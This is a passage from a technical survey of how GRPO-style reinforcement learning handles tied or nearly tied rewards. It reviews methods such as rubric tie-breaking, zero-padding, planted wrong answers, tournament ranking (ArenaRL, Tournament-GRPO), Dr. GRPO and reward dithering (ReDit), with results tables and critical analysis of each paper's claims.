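The rubric scores broke 32% to 42% of the ties. They broke a larger share when all the answers were wrong (54% to 61%) than when all were right (18% to 31%), perhaps because the rubrics came from contrasts between success and failure. Discarding tied groups had no consistent effect on accuracy, while ARBOR improved on GRPO by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points. Qwen3-Plus also judged accuracy in the tests, which could favour ARBOR. But the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, which needs no judge, also rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points.

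These gains can't all be credited to the rescued groups, because ARBOR adds rubric scores to the other groups as well. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version that used the rubrics only to break ties.

The weight of one tenth also limits the rubric score's influence less than it appears to. In a tied group the basic reward is constant, so it cancels, by the TraceLift lemma. If the program then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the factor of one tenth cancels too. The rubric score therefore produces full-sized advantages in these groups, where the basic reward cannot correct its mistakes.

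### Padding with zeros and planting wrong answers

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested several remedies for ties at the top score. They trained two models only on mathematics problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. A program checked the answers, so the ties didn't come from a lenient judge.

One remedy, zero-padding, adds imaginary zeros to the group's rewards when the program calculates the mean and standard deviation. With eight correct answers and two zeros, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5. Three zeros raise this to +0.61. Another remedy has the policy write two deliberately wrong answers to replace two of the eight correct ones. The six remaining correct answers then get +0.58 each, and the wrong ones get −1.73 each. The table gives the average score on eight tests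 of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two padded zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three padded zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Added judge's score for reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Added reward-model score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Two planted wrong answers | 31.5 | 41.2 |

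Ordinary GRPO improved the larger model by three points even though every training problem had produced a tie beforehand. One likely reason is that some of the ties happened by chance. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting all eight answers in a group right, so most of its later groups on that problem will contain a mistake.

Zero-padding helped the smaller model but left the larger one well behind ordinary GRPO. It gives all the answers in a tied group the same positive advantage, so it adds no information about which is better. If the policy always answers correctly, this reinforcement has no direction on average, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely, and over many groups these effects cancel. In any single group, though, the policy moves towards whichever answers happened to come up most often. Such chance movements can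 build on one another, as they seem to have done in the experiment where a model had to output 1 or 2, so zero-padding could gradually narrow the range of answers. (Adding random noise to the rewards, the subject of a later case, also creates advantages without information.)

Planting wrong answers worked best on average for both models, since it provided a real contrast with the correct answers. Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, because on one of the eight tests the smaller model's score ranged from 19% to 32% depending on the training method, enough to shift the average by more than a point. The method would be difficult to use for essays or advice. The program would need a way to verify that the planted answers are worse, and a judge that gives nearly everything full marks might give them full marks too.

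### Rubrics that change with the policy

A judge can also apply a more demanding rubric once the policy satisfies the old one. Chen and colleagues developed RACE for this purpose. It finds groups in which the rewards hardly vary or most pairs tie, then checks how similar the answers are in wording and meaning. If the answers are near-copies, RACE leaves the group out of the policy's training. If they differ, it also leaves the group out, but it attributes the similar scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the rubric writer. When too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, RACE stops training the policy and trains the rubric writer until that stops helping.

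A new rubric earns more reward the further apart it scores the two stored answers, as long as it keeps their old order. In a fully tied group the old order is arbitrary, so the rubric writer could learn to prefer one answer for no reason. About 5% of the stored pairs in the sample the researchers examined were this close.

With RACE, the policy averaged 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for an earlier method with fixed phases. The 71.3 comes from previously published results, so the researchers' own comparisons are better evidence. When the program trained the policy on every group, including those with little variation, the average fell to 70.8. Fully tied groups have almost no effect on the policy, so most of this drop probably came from nearly tied groups, in which GRPO magnifies tiny differences. Discarding tied groups without the rest of RACE gave an average of 70.9.

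The rubrics became more demanding. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, a late rubric requires the equations, an explanation of why the best shape is a square, and an area of 144. The share of criteria that name an expected value rose from 10% to 18%. However, ties barely decreased, from about 24% of groups around step 50 to 22% around step 700, and the average standard deviation within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064. The rubrics became more demanding about as fast as the policy improved, but each update of the rubric writer requires 1,024 judge evaluations, twice as many as a policy update.

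## Travel plans with nearly equal scores, and ranking by tournament

A group with nearly tied scores can mislead the policy more than a fully tied one, because GRPO scales small differences up to the size of large ones. Alibaba ran into this problem while training agents to plan trips and write research reports. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent's answers grow more alike as it improves, so the judge's scores within a group crowd into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. They call this discriminative collapse. The judge's score for the same answer also varies between readings, so the small gaps that remain may be mostly error.

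Their direct evidence comes from one example query. During training, the judge scored each answer in that query's group once, and the researchers measured how much the scores differed between answers. They then had the judge score every answer repeatedly and measured how much each answer's scores varied. The two amounts were comparable. This may mean the original scores reflected little or no real difference in quality, because the variance of a single round of scores is the variance of true quality plus the variance of the judge's error. If that total equals the error variance, the variance of true quality is zero. One query isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

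### Full-sized advantages from small errors

Suppose a policy writes eight travel plans that all deserve 0.85, and the judge's scores are off by one or two hundredths.

| Judge's score | Number of plans | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with the mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1 | +1.63 | +0.02 |
| 0.86 | 2 | +0.82 | +0.01 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 2 | −0.82 | −0.01 |
| 0.83 | 1 | −1.63 | −0.02 |

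Unless all the scores in a group are equal, GRPO's squared advantages average 1 (ignoring the tiny ε), whether the scores differ by hundredths or by whole points. These eight plans therefore affect training as much as eight plans that really differ.

The next time the policy writes such a group, the errors are different and favour other plans. If the errors are independent, a hundred such steps move the policy only about ten times as far as one step, whereas a hundred steps in the same direction would move it a hundred times as far.

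In most groups, the scores reflect both real differences between answers and the judge's error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats this error as normally distributed noise, which can flip the sign of an advantage. Under that assumption, an answer one standard deviation above the mean of a group of eight gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time if the error is as large as the true spread, and 64% of the time if the error is three times as large.

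*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports an extreme case from training a model to recommend items. The reward was the share of up to 40 people who had named a recommended item. If only one list in a group contained a named item, and only one person had named it, that list got the same advantage as if everyone had named it. In one run, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. That run did not control list length, and a different model trained normally with that control, so the paper treats this amplification as a worst case.

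Rewards of 0 or 1 limit the problem. In a group of eight, their standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards tie, so dividing by it changes a group's weight by at most a factor of 1.5. A coarse score can be safer than a fine one here because rounding turns most small errors into ties. But if an error makes one plan the only one in its group to score 1, that plan still gets an advantage of +2.65.

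### Training without the division

The simplest remedy is to drop the division, as DeepSeek did for *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this for a different reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They found that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length, because that division softened the penalty on long wrong answers. They tested it on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, where it kept wrong answers shorter, but they did not test it with a judge.

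With the eight equal plans, Dr. GRPO reduces the largest advantage from 1.63 to 0.02, so groups with clear differences outweigh noisy ones. But it doesn't correct errors in the order within the noisy group. If nearly every group's scores fall between 0.8 and 0.9, there are few clear groups to outweigh the noise. Adam, the optimiser that Alibaba used, may then enlarge the noise again when it rescales its steps.

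Dropping the division can also weaken the updates from rare successes, which a policy needs to learn from when it explores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with rewards of 0 or 1, the update on a prompt is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. A group with one success in eight therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. In the paper's simulation of 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

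No method consistently wins in experiments on language models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on school mathematics, using a model with about a billion parameters. Dr. GRPO scored 0.3 points higher in one run and 1.8 higher in another, but these gaps were no larger than the differences between runs.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO using a judge's scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports in groups of eight, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The untrained model scored 32.1 on Deep Research Bench, a test of such reports. When the judge gave each report one overall rating, the model trained with GRPO scored 38.6 after 600 steps but fell back to 32.1 after 1,100. With Dr. GRPO, it scored 36.0 and then 37.4. Amplified noise could explain GRPO's decline, but GRPO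 kept improving between the same two checkpoints when the researchers changed the judge or used a smaller policy. GRPO also stayed ahead of Dr. GRPO when the judge rated each criterion separately, scoring 41.2 to 37.5 at the later checkpoint. Each result comes from a single training run.

### From paired comparisons to advantages

ArenaRL, Alibaba's method, replaces the scores with ranks. For each query, the policy first generates one answer, called the anchor, by greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token). It then generates the rest of the group by ordinary sampling.

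The judge reads two answers together, along with the reasoning and tool calls that produced them, and scores both against a rubric. Since judges often favour an answer because of its position, the judge does this twice, with the order reversed the second time. The program then adds up each answer's two scores.

The tournament has two stages:

1. The judge compares every other answer with the anchor, and the program sorts the group by the resulting scores. This gives each answer a seed.
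2. The answers play a knockout tournament in which the top seed first meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on. Without seeds, the two best answers might meet in the first round, and one of them would rank among the worst.

An answer's rank depends on how many rounds it survives, and answers that lose in the same round are ordered by their scores so far. The winner has rank 0. In a group of N answers, the reward is

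r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

and the program standardises these rewards as GRPO does. For eight answers, the advantages are always +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

The tournament therefore still amplifies small differences. Eight equally good travel plans get advantages ranging from -1.53 to 1.53, so the tournament can help only by ordering plans more accurately. Paired comparison may do this, since GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had scored the same. But in a small test with complete sets of comparisons, paired comparison ranked answers no better than separate scores did.

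A full round-robin compares every answer with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. The seeded tournament takes 2N − 2, or 14 and 30. Each comparison requires two calls to the judge, one for each order of the two answers. In a trial on travel planning with groups of eight, policies trained with the seeded tournament won 32.5% of comparisons against reference answers from strong commercial models, almost the same as the 32.9% for full round-robin. Policies trained by comparing each answer only with the anchor, which takes half as many comparisons as the tournament, won 27.8%. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings used as many comparisons as the seeded one but gave 30.2%, which suggests that seeding helps.

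### Results against GRPO and GSPO

The Alibaba researchers compared ArenaRL with GRPO and with group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant that clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token's. For GRPO and GSPO, the same judge model scored each answer separately. All the policies started from Qwen3-8B-Base after supervised training on examples.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GSPO | ArenaRL |
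|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| Research, win rate of completed reports | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research, share of tasks completed | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 80.3 |

Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet judged the travel plans and research reports, and the win rates are averages of the two. Qwen3-Max was also the judge during training, so half of each win rate came from the model whose verdicts ArenaRL was trained on. The models' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time. Language models also scored the writing tests.

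GRPO did not improve travel planning, as one would expect if it had trained on noise. But the comparison with ArenaRL changes more than the form of the reward. The judge read only the final answers for GRPO and GSPO, but for ArenaRL it also read the reasoning and tool calls, which counted in the travel and research evaluations. The research figures for GRPO are also uncertain, because the model it trained completed only 17 of the 100 test tasks.

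ArenaRL's win rate in travel planning rose with group size, from 20.8% with two answers per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Even with two answers it beat GRPO's 16.4%, although the reward can then take only two values, one for the winner and one for the loser. This suggests that at least part of the gain came from the judge comparing answers side by side, and that finer ranks were not essential.

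### Repeated tournaments without seeds

In Tournament-GRPO, Yang and colleagues pair reports at random and repeat the tournament instead of seeding it. The judge must choose a winner in every match, and each win earns a point. With eight reports, a knockout takes seven calls to the judge and gives the champion three points, the other finalist two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the remaining four none. One knockout therefore gives a coarse reward, with 7 of the 28 pairs tied. Repeating it with new pairings separates more reports and reduces the effect of luck in the draw. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench for versions in which the judge compares two reports at a time and several that use separate scores.

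| Reward | Judge calls per query | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one rating per report | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, one rating per criterion | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, one rating per criterion | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
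| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

At the later checkpoint, every version that compared reports beat ordinary GRPO with separate scores. The number of knockouts had no consistent effect. Four did worse than three at the first checkpoint and much better at the second, probably because of variation between runs, since the researchers trained each version only once. One knockout, despite its many ties, ended level with the full set of comparisons. So did GDPO, which never compares two reports and standardises the scores for each criterion before adding them. Separate scores can therefore work about as well as comparisons if the program combines them differently.

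The researchers also had Qwen3-30B, which took no part in training, grade the policies from step 600. The tournament versions still did best, scoring 38.6 to 43.1, against 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for GDPO. GRPO with one rating per criterion came last among the trained policies at 24.2, although it had led the methods with separate scores under the training judge. It had apparently learned what that particular judge rated highly. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, the tournaments led GRPO by at most about two points.

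Training with one knockout tournament per query took 60 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the methods that score each report separately, even though it needed no more calls to the judge. It took longer because the judge has to read two long reports per call, and each round must wait for the one before.

### Keeping only the order of the rewards

A program can also rank answers by their separate scores, without comparing the answers directly. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this with trained reward models. It gives the answer with the highest reward an advantage of +2 and the lowest −2, and spaces the others evenly between them.

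Ranking makes the biggest difference when one score is extreme. Suppose seven plans score from 0.80 to 0.86 in steps of 0.01, and an eighth fails with 0.10. The failure inflates the standard deviation, so GRPO gives the best plan +0.50 and the seventh best +0.25, which hardly distinguishes them. GOPO gives them +2.00 and −1.43. This is better if the order of the seven is right, but GOPO also penalises the seventh plan almost as heavily as the failed one, which gets −2.

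In comparisons judged by GPT-5, answers from GOPO's policies beat those from GRPO's 50% to 60% of the time at most checkpoints. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speed probably comes from larger updates. In a group of eight, the root mean square of GOPO's advantages is about 31% larger than that of GRPO's, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Choi and colleagues also found that GOPO's policies moved away from the reference model faster.

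GOPO does not fix discriminative collapse, and it amplifies small differences by design. Its formula also requires a different rank for every answer, so if a judge gave all eight answers a 7, the program would have to assign the advantages from +2 to −2 arbitrarily.

### Whether forced ranking narrows the policy

A ranking with no ties must put one of two equally good answers first. This is more likely to matter in ArenaRL because it has the judge read each pair in both orders. If the judge simply favours whichever answer comes first, that bias cancels out across the two readings and the totals are equal. The published algorithm then advances the second-listed answer, which in the first round is the lower seed.

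An example from Tournament-GRPO shows how unreliable a forced ranking can be. The query asked for a research methodology on sanitation in low-cost housing in South Africa. The program ran two knockouts among eight answers and gave one plausible answer a reward of 1.0 and another 0.0. Yang and colleagues point to clumsier organisation and wording in the second, so the judge had some reason to prefer the first. But the top answer had only three points in total, which is what a champion earns from a single knockout. The champion of each knockout must therefore have lost its first match in the other and scored nothing there. This would happen about 29% of the time if the judge chose every winner by tossing a coin, and never if one answer reliably beat the rest.

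Random rankings can narrow a policy even though they favour no answer on average. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally good answers, and the judge picks winners at random. While the policy is evenly split, most groups contain both answers, and the random rankings shift it towards one of them. As the policy favours that answer more, more groups contain only copies of it. The copies' advantages add up to zero, so ranking them doesn't change the balance between the two answers. In the simple softmax policy from the three-answer case, the variance of each random step in the gap between the two logits is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first answer. At p = 0.95 it is about a fifth of its value at p = 0.5. The policy therefore moves more slowly as it narrows, so over a long run it spends most of its time narrow, unless a KL penalty or training on other prompts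 pulls it back.

A coarse judge that gave both answers a 7 would cause no such drift, because their scores would tie. Finely graded scores with small random errors would cause about as much drift as a forced ranking, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. The objection is therefore stronger when a tournament replaces ties between equally good answers than when it replaces noisy scores.

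The judge's choices may also follow a slight but steady preference, such as one for longer itineraries. A tournament records only which plan won, so a preference that would move a score by a hundredth can decide every match and push the policy in the same direction each time. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse rewards of this kind in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so no change in the policy can raise their average. GRPO still follows them and amplifies them slightly, by a factor of 8/7 in a group of eight. If the judge's preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy may keep shifting without settling.

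ArenaRL's anchor might add to the narrowing or reduce it. The anchor is the policy's greedy answer, and ordinary sampling would seldom produce that exact text, but ArenaRL includes it in every group and gives it an advantage like the others. If it usually ranks above the middle, training reinforces the policy's most typical answer at every step, whereas if it usually ranks below, training pushes the policy away from that answer.

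None of the three ranking papers reports how varied its trained policies' answers are. Gao and colleagues measured a loss of variety under GRPO, but with rewards for diversity or for matching a target distribution. The closest comparison is an ordinary GRPO run with a reward model's fine scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts how many distinct answers a model gave to each prompt of NoveltyBench, a test of variety, before and after such training. The number fell from 5.28 to 2.08 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.95 to 2.31 for Llama-3.3-70B. GX-Chen and colleagues, who also used fine scores, found almost no change in a similar count for a smaller model. Variety can therefore fall sharply or hardly at all when scores rarely tie, and similar measurements on tournament-trained policies would show which happens under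 forced ranking.

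## Adding random noise to break ties

A tournament breaks ties by having the judge make more comparisons. Adding random noise to the scores also breaks ties, but it takes almost no computation and ignores the content of the answers. If the noise improves training, coarse scores must do harm partly because they vary too little, and not only because they hide differences in quality.

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call reward dithering. The program scores a group as usual, then adds an independent random number with a mean of zero to each reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. The noise is either uniform between −a and a, or Gaussian with the same standard deviation, a/√3. The main experiments set a to 0.05 and scale the noise to the size of the reward. With uniform noise, a correct final answer worth 2 points earns between 1.9 and 2.1, and a wrong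 one earns between −0.1 and 0.1.

The rewards came from rules that checked the answer and its format, so no judge was involved. Each group had only four answers, which makes ties common. If the model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, about its starting accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K, then 52% of groups tie on correctness.

The method was meant to stabilise the gradient, which determines how each batch changes the model's parameters. In ordinary GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient's overall size often fell below 0.01 and sometimes jumped above 5. Adding noise made it much steadier. Wei and colleagues attribute the vanishing gradients to equal rewards and the spikes to answers that suddenly turn from wrong to right. The first explanation follows from GRPO's formula. The second is doubtful, because a lone correct answer among four has an advantage of at most 1.73,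 and noise this small barely changes it.

The table gives accuracy in percent with Gaussian noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read diagrams, took the geometry test.

| Model and test | GRPO, 1,000 steps | GRPO, 9,000 steps | ReDit, 1,000 steps | ReDit, 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 47.9 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.7 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Geometry3K | 40.6 | 43.1 | 43.7 | 44.7 |
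| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.0 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Ministral-8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 56.3 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 61.8 |

The abstract reports that ReDit matches GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps and does 4% better after equal training. The first figure is roughly right for most rows, but it means little on MATH, where GRPO was almost at its final score after 1,000 steps. Only MATH shows a gain above four points, and GRPO had reached 49.5% there at step 2,000 before its score fell. The other gains are between one and three points. Geometry3K has 601 test questions, so the random choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of two points. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs. Still, ReDit finished ahead in all seven rows, which would be surprising if the added noise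 had no effect.

### The argument from reward variance

Wei and colleagues justify the noise with a theory of how quickly a policy can improve, from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The theory centres on reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's answers to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly sampled answers, so it is low when the policy's likely answers all score about the same.

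Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The reason is visible in the three-answer case, where the push on each logit is p_i times the gap between that answer's reward and the mean. If all the likely answers score within a thousandth of one another, every push is tiny. The proof also has to rule out a gradient that starts small and grows quickly, which it does by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

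A second theorem compares two reward models. The first ranks every pair of answers correctly but spaces the scores so closely that learning can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer much higher than the rest. The policy learns faster from the second model, in a time at most proportional to the inverse of that answer's initial probability.

Both theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The first covers any policy that chooses tokens through a softmax, as language models do. The second applies only when every answer has its own adjustable logit, so reinforcing one answer can't make a similar one more likely.

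Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B on chat prompts, with a strong reward model standing in for true quality. They multiplied that model's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which made a reward that was still perfectly accurate but separated answers weakly. Over three runs, the policy's true quality rose more slowly with this reward than with less accurate reward models. Across the reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after half a pass through the training prompts, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlations were 0.41 for variance alone and 0.89 for the average. A reward therefore has to both separate the answers and rank them roughly correctly.

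### Whether the theory applies to GRPO

That experiment used RLOO, which compares answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their scores. GRPO's division would cancel the factor of 0.001, as it cancelled d in the example of seven 7s and one higher score. Apart from the effects of ε and the KL penalty, a GRPO policy would learn as fast from the deliberately weakened reward model as from the original.

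Razin and colleagues ran GRPO, but with four public reward models and only two answers per prompt. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which answer scored higher, as Gao and colleagues point out. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance (0.41) produced the largest gain in true quality, 0.131, while the one with the highest variance (0.55) produced a gain of 0.080. For two Llama models, all four reward models produced similar gains. The highest-variance reward model still produced the largest rise in its own reward, partly because the same change in the policy moves a more spread-out reward further.

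Low variance can still slow GRPO when it comes from something other than the scale of the scores. If a policy almost never succeeds, or almost always does, every response in most groups gets the same score. The differences from the group mean are then zero, and dividing them by the standard deviation can't help. The slowdown is still milder than it would be without the division, as Bay and Yearick showed for rewards of 0 or 1. But the division also amplifies noise, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in the estimated update grows as one over the reward variance. Razin and colleagues had already warned of a similar problem with multiplying rewards to inflate their variance.

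ReDit adds yet another kind of variance. Wei and colleagues replace V with V + σ² in the lower bound on training time, where σ² is the variance of the noise, and conclude that training can be faster. But V measures differences between answers under a fixed scoring rule. Fresh noise isn't tied to any answer, so each answer's average reward stays the same. With exact gradients, which the theorem assumes, the noise would average out and training would take just as long. Even if the lower bound did fall, training wouldn't necessarily be faster.

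The second theorem gives no better support for adding noise. Wei and colleagues take it to mean that an effective reward needs some randomness. But the theorem's inaccurate reward model gives the policy the most useful information it could get, because it reliably singles out a good answer rather than scoring at random.

### Noise in a tied group

Suppose four answers are all correct, and the noise adds 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04 to their rewards. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.10, −0.37, +0.73 and −1.46. As with the equally good travel plans, the size of the noise hardly matters, and the direction of the update is unrelated to the answers' quality.

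Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. They multiply each noisy reward directly by the gradient of the answer's log-probability and use the fact that the noise has a mean of zero. Their proof leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which depends on the noise. As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, normalisation is nonlinear, so equal expected rewards need not produce equal expected advantages.

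The gap in the proof matters little in ReDit's setting. In a fully tied group, each answer is equally likely to receive any of the random advantages, so the expected update is zero whether or not they are divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers whose rewards are one point apart, noise with a = 0.05 shrinks the expected advantages by about a tenth of a percent. That the noise adds almost no bias also limits the method, because noise that changes nothing on average can't help the policy learn which tied answer is better.

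The gap would matter more with finely graded judge scores. If one answer in eight scores 0.01 points above the rest because it really is better, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. Adding Gaussian noise with a = 0.05 reduces its expected advantage to about +0.3, because the noise is nearly three times as large as the real difference.

Three of ReDit's own results make it hard to credit the gains to broken ties. The first concerns the size of the noise. In tied groups it should hardly matter, yet on GSM8K the policy scored 86.0% after 1,000 steps with a at 0.01 and 89.0% with a at 0.05. (Some groups with equal correctness may still have differed slightly, since one formatting rule deducts a thousandth of a point per trailing character, and larger noise would drown such trivial differences.)

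ReDit also raised the score of Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, from 86.1% to 87.7%. Without that division, tied groups contribute very little to the update, because the noise on a 2-point correctness reward has a standard deviation of about 0.06, whereas a lone correct answer among four scores 1.5 above the mean. The gain was still about as large as with GRPO, so either the noise helps in some other way or differences between runs account for much of the improvement.

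The last experiment replaced the rules with a trained reward model that gives continuous scores. Noise made no clear difference there, with final scores of 88.1% and 88.6% for the two kinds of noise and 88.2% without noise. Wei and colleagues conclude that ReDit specifically fixes the problems of discrete rewards. But training on the continuous scores, which should seldom tie, also gave worse results than training on the plain rules, which reached 89.1%. Having fewer ties did not make up for whatever accuracy the reward model lacked.

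The paper also reports that ReDit outperforms discarding tied groups, a method that reached 88.0%. The GRPO results listed in that comparison are identical at every checkpoint to those of the reward-model run. Discarding ties appears to have hurt performance relative to the main GRPO run, which reached 89.1%.

### How random rewards can change behaviour

In a fully tied group, ReDit trains the policy on random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied training on random rewards alone in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, giving each answer a reward of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. They prove that the expected raw gradient is zero. For any set of coin tosses, the opposite set is equally likely and reverses every advantage, so their gradients cancel in expectation.

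The spread of the gradients is not zero. Its covariance, which describes how far and in which directions the random steps go, is

(1 − 2^(1−G)) / G · F

where G is the group size and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the policy's answer probabilities are to each parameter. The coins contain no information about correctness, but the model and the prompts determine F and therefore which kinds of behaviour the steps can change. With F held fixed, the covariance is about 1.76 times as large for groups of four as for groups of eight.

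Random steps that average to zero can still change average behaviour, because probabilities aren't a linear function of logits. Suppose a policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and a random step moves the logit of a correct answer up or down by 1 with equal chance. Its accuracy becomes 23.2% or 3.9%, an average of 13.6%. If it starts at 90%, the same steps lower average accuracy to 86.4%. Mao and colleagues give the general formula, in which the average change depends on the curvature and can be positive or negative. They present it as an intuition for smooth measures of behaviour, since accuracy measured on each question's most likely answer changes in jumps.

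The experiments took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training and trained each for 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic problems. For the version saved at the end of the first and longest phase, rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. For a version saved shortly after the next phase began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

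Random rewards evidently worked by drawing on an ability the model already had. Mao and colleagues replaced the text of the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

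ReDit's gains could have a similar source. Its models were already instruction-tuned and had less room to improve, but the random-reward results show how much the outcome can vary when only the random draws differ. A fair test would need several runs of each method.

Random steps also don't necessarily make a policy explore, in the sense of sampling more varied answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that noise encourages exploration, but they measured accuracy and gradients, not the variety of the answers. Over a long run, ranking equally good answers at random tends to leave a policy producing a narrow range of answers, and noise in tied groups should have the same effect. Some evidence for this comes from chat training with a reward model's dense, noisy scores, where Li and colleagues found that dropping the division improved both quality and variety.

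### Later experiments with noisy rewards

ReDit seems to have no published replication. The nearest later studies flip right-or-wrong rewards, which is harsher than ReDit's noise because it can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports final scores of 0.604 and 0.603 with noise rates of 5% and 30%, compared with 0.600 without noise. The noise did not prevent learning, but it did not clearly help either. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), flipping the rewards on some hard prompts worsened GRPO's results with Qwen3-4B-Base.

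*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out that random flips keep the standard deviation away from zero, which is the benefit ReDit relies on. It also proves that, in its model of training, the flips lower the accuracy at which the policy settles.

A formula in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) separates variance from information directly. For rewards of 0 or 1, the expected advantage of a good answer minus that of a bad one is

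J / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and J is 1 minus the rates at which the grader fails good answers and passes bad ones. If half the answers are good, a perfect grader gives a gap of 2, and a grader with both error rates at 10% gives 1.6. A coin toss has the same standard deviation as either, 0.5, which is the highest possible for such rewards. Its J is zero, so the gap is zero too.

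### Adding the noise before rounding

Engineers who digitise sound also use dithering, but they add the noise before rounding the signal, which makes a large difference. For example, a judge would round two answers with true qualities of 7.05 and 7.45 to 7. If uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 is added first, the weaker answer rounds up to 8 only 5% of the time and the stronger one 45% of the time. Their average scores are then 7.05 and 7.45, so the better answer earns more reward over many updates. ReDit adds its noise after rounding, when both answers already score 7, so their averages stay equal however many times noise is added.

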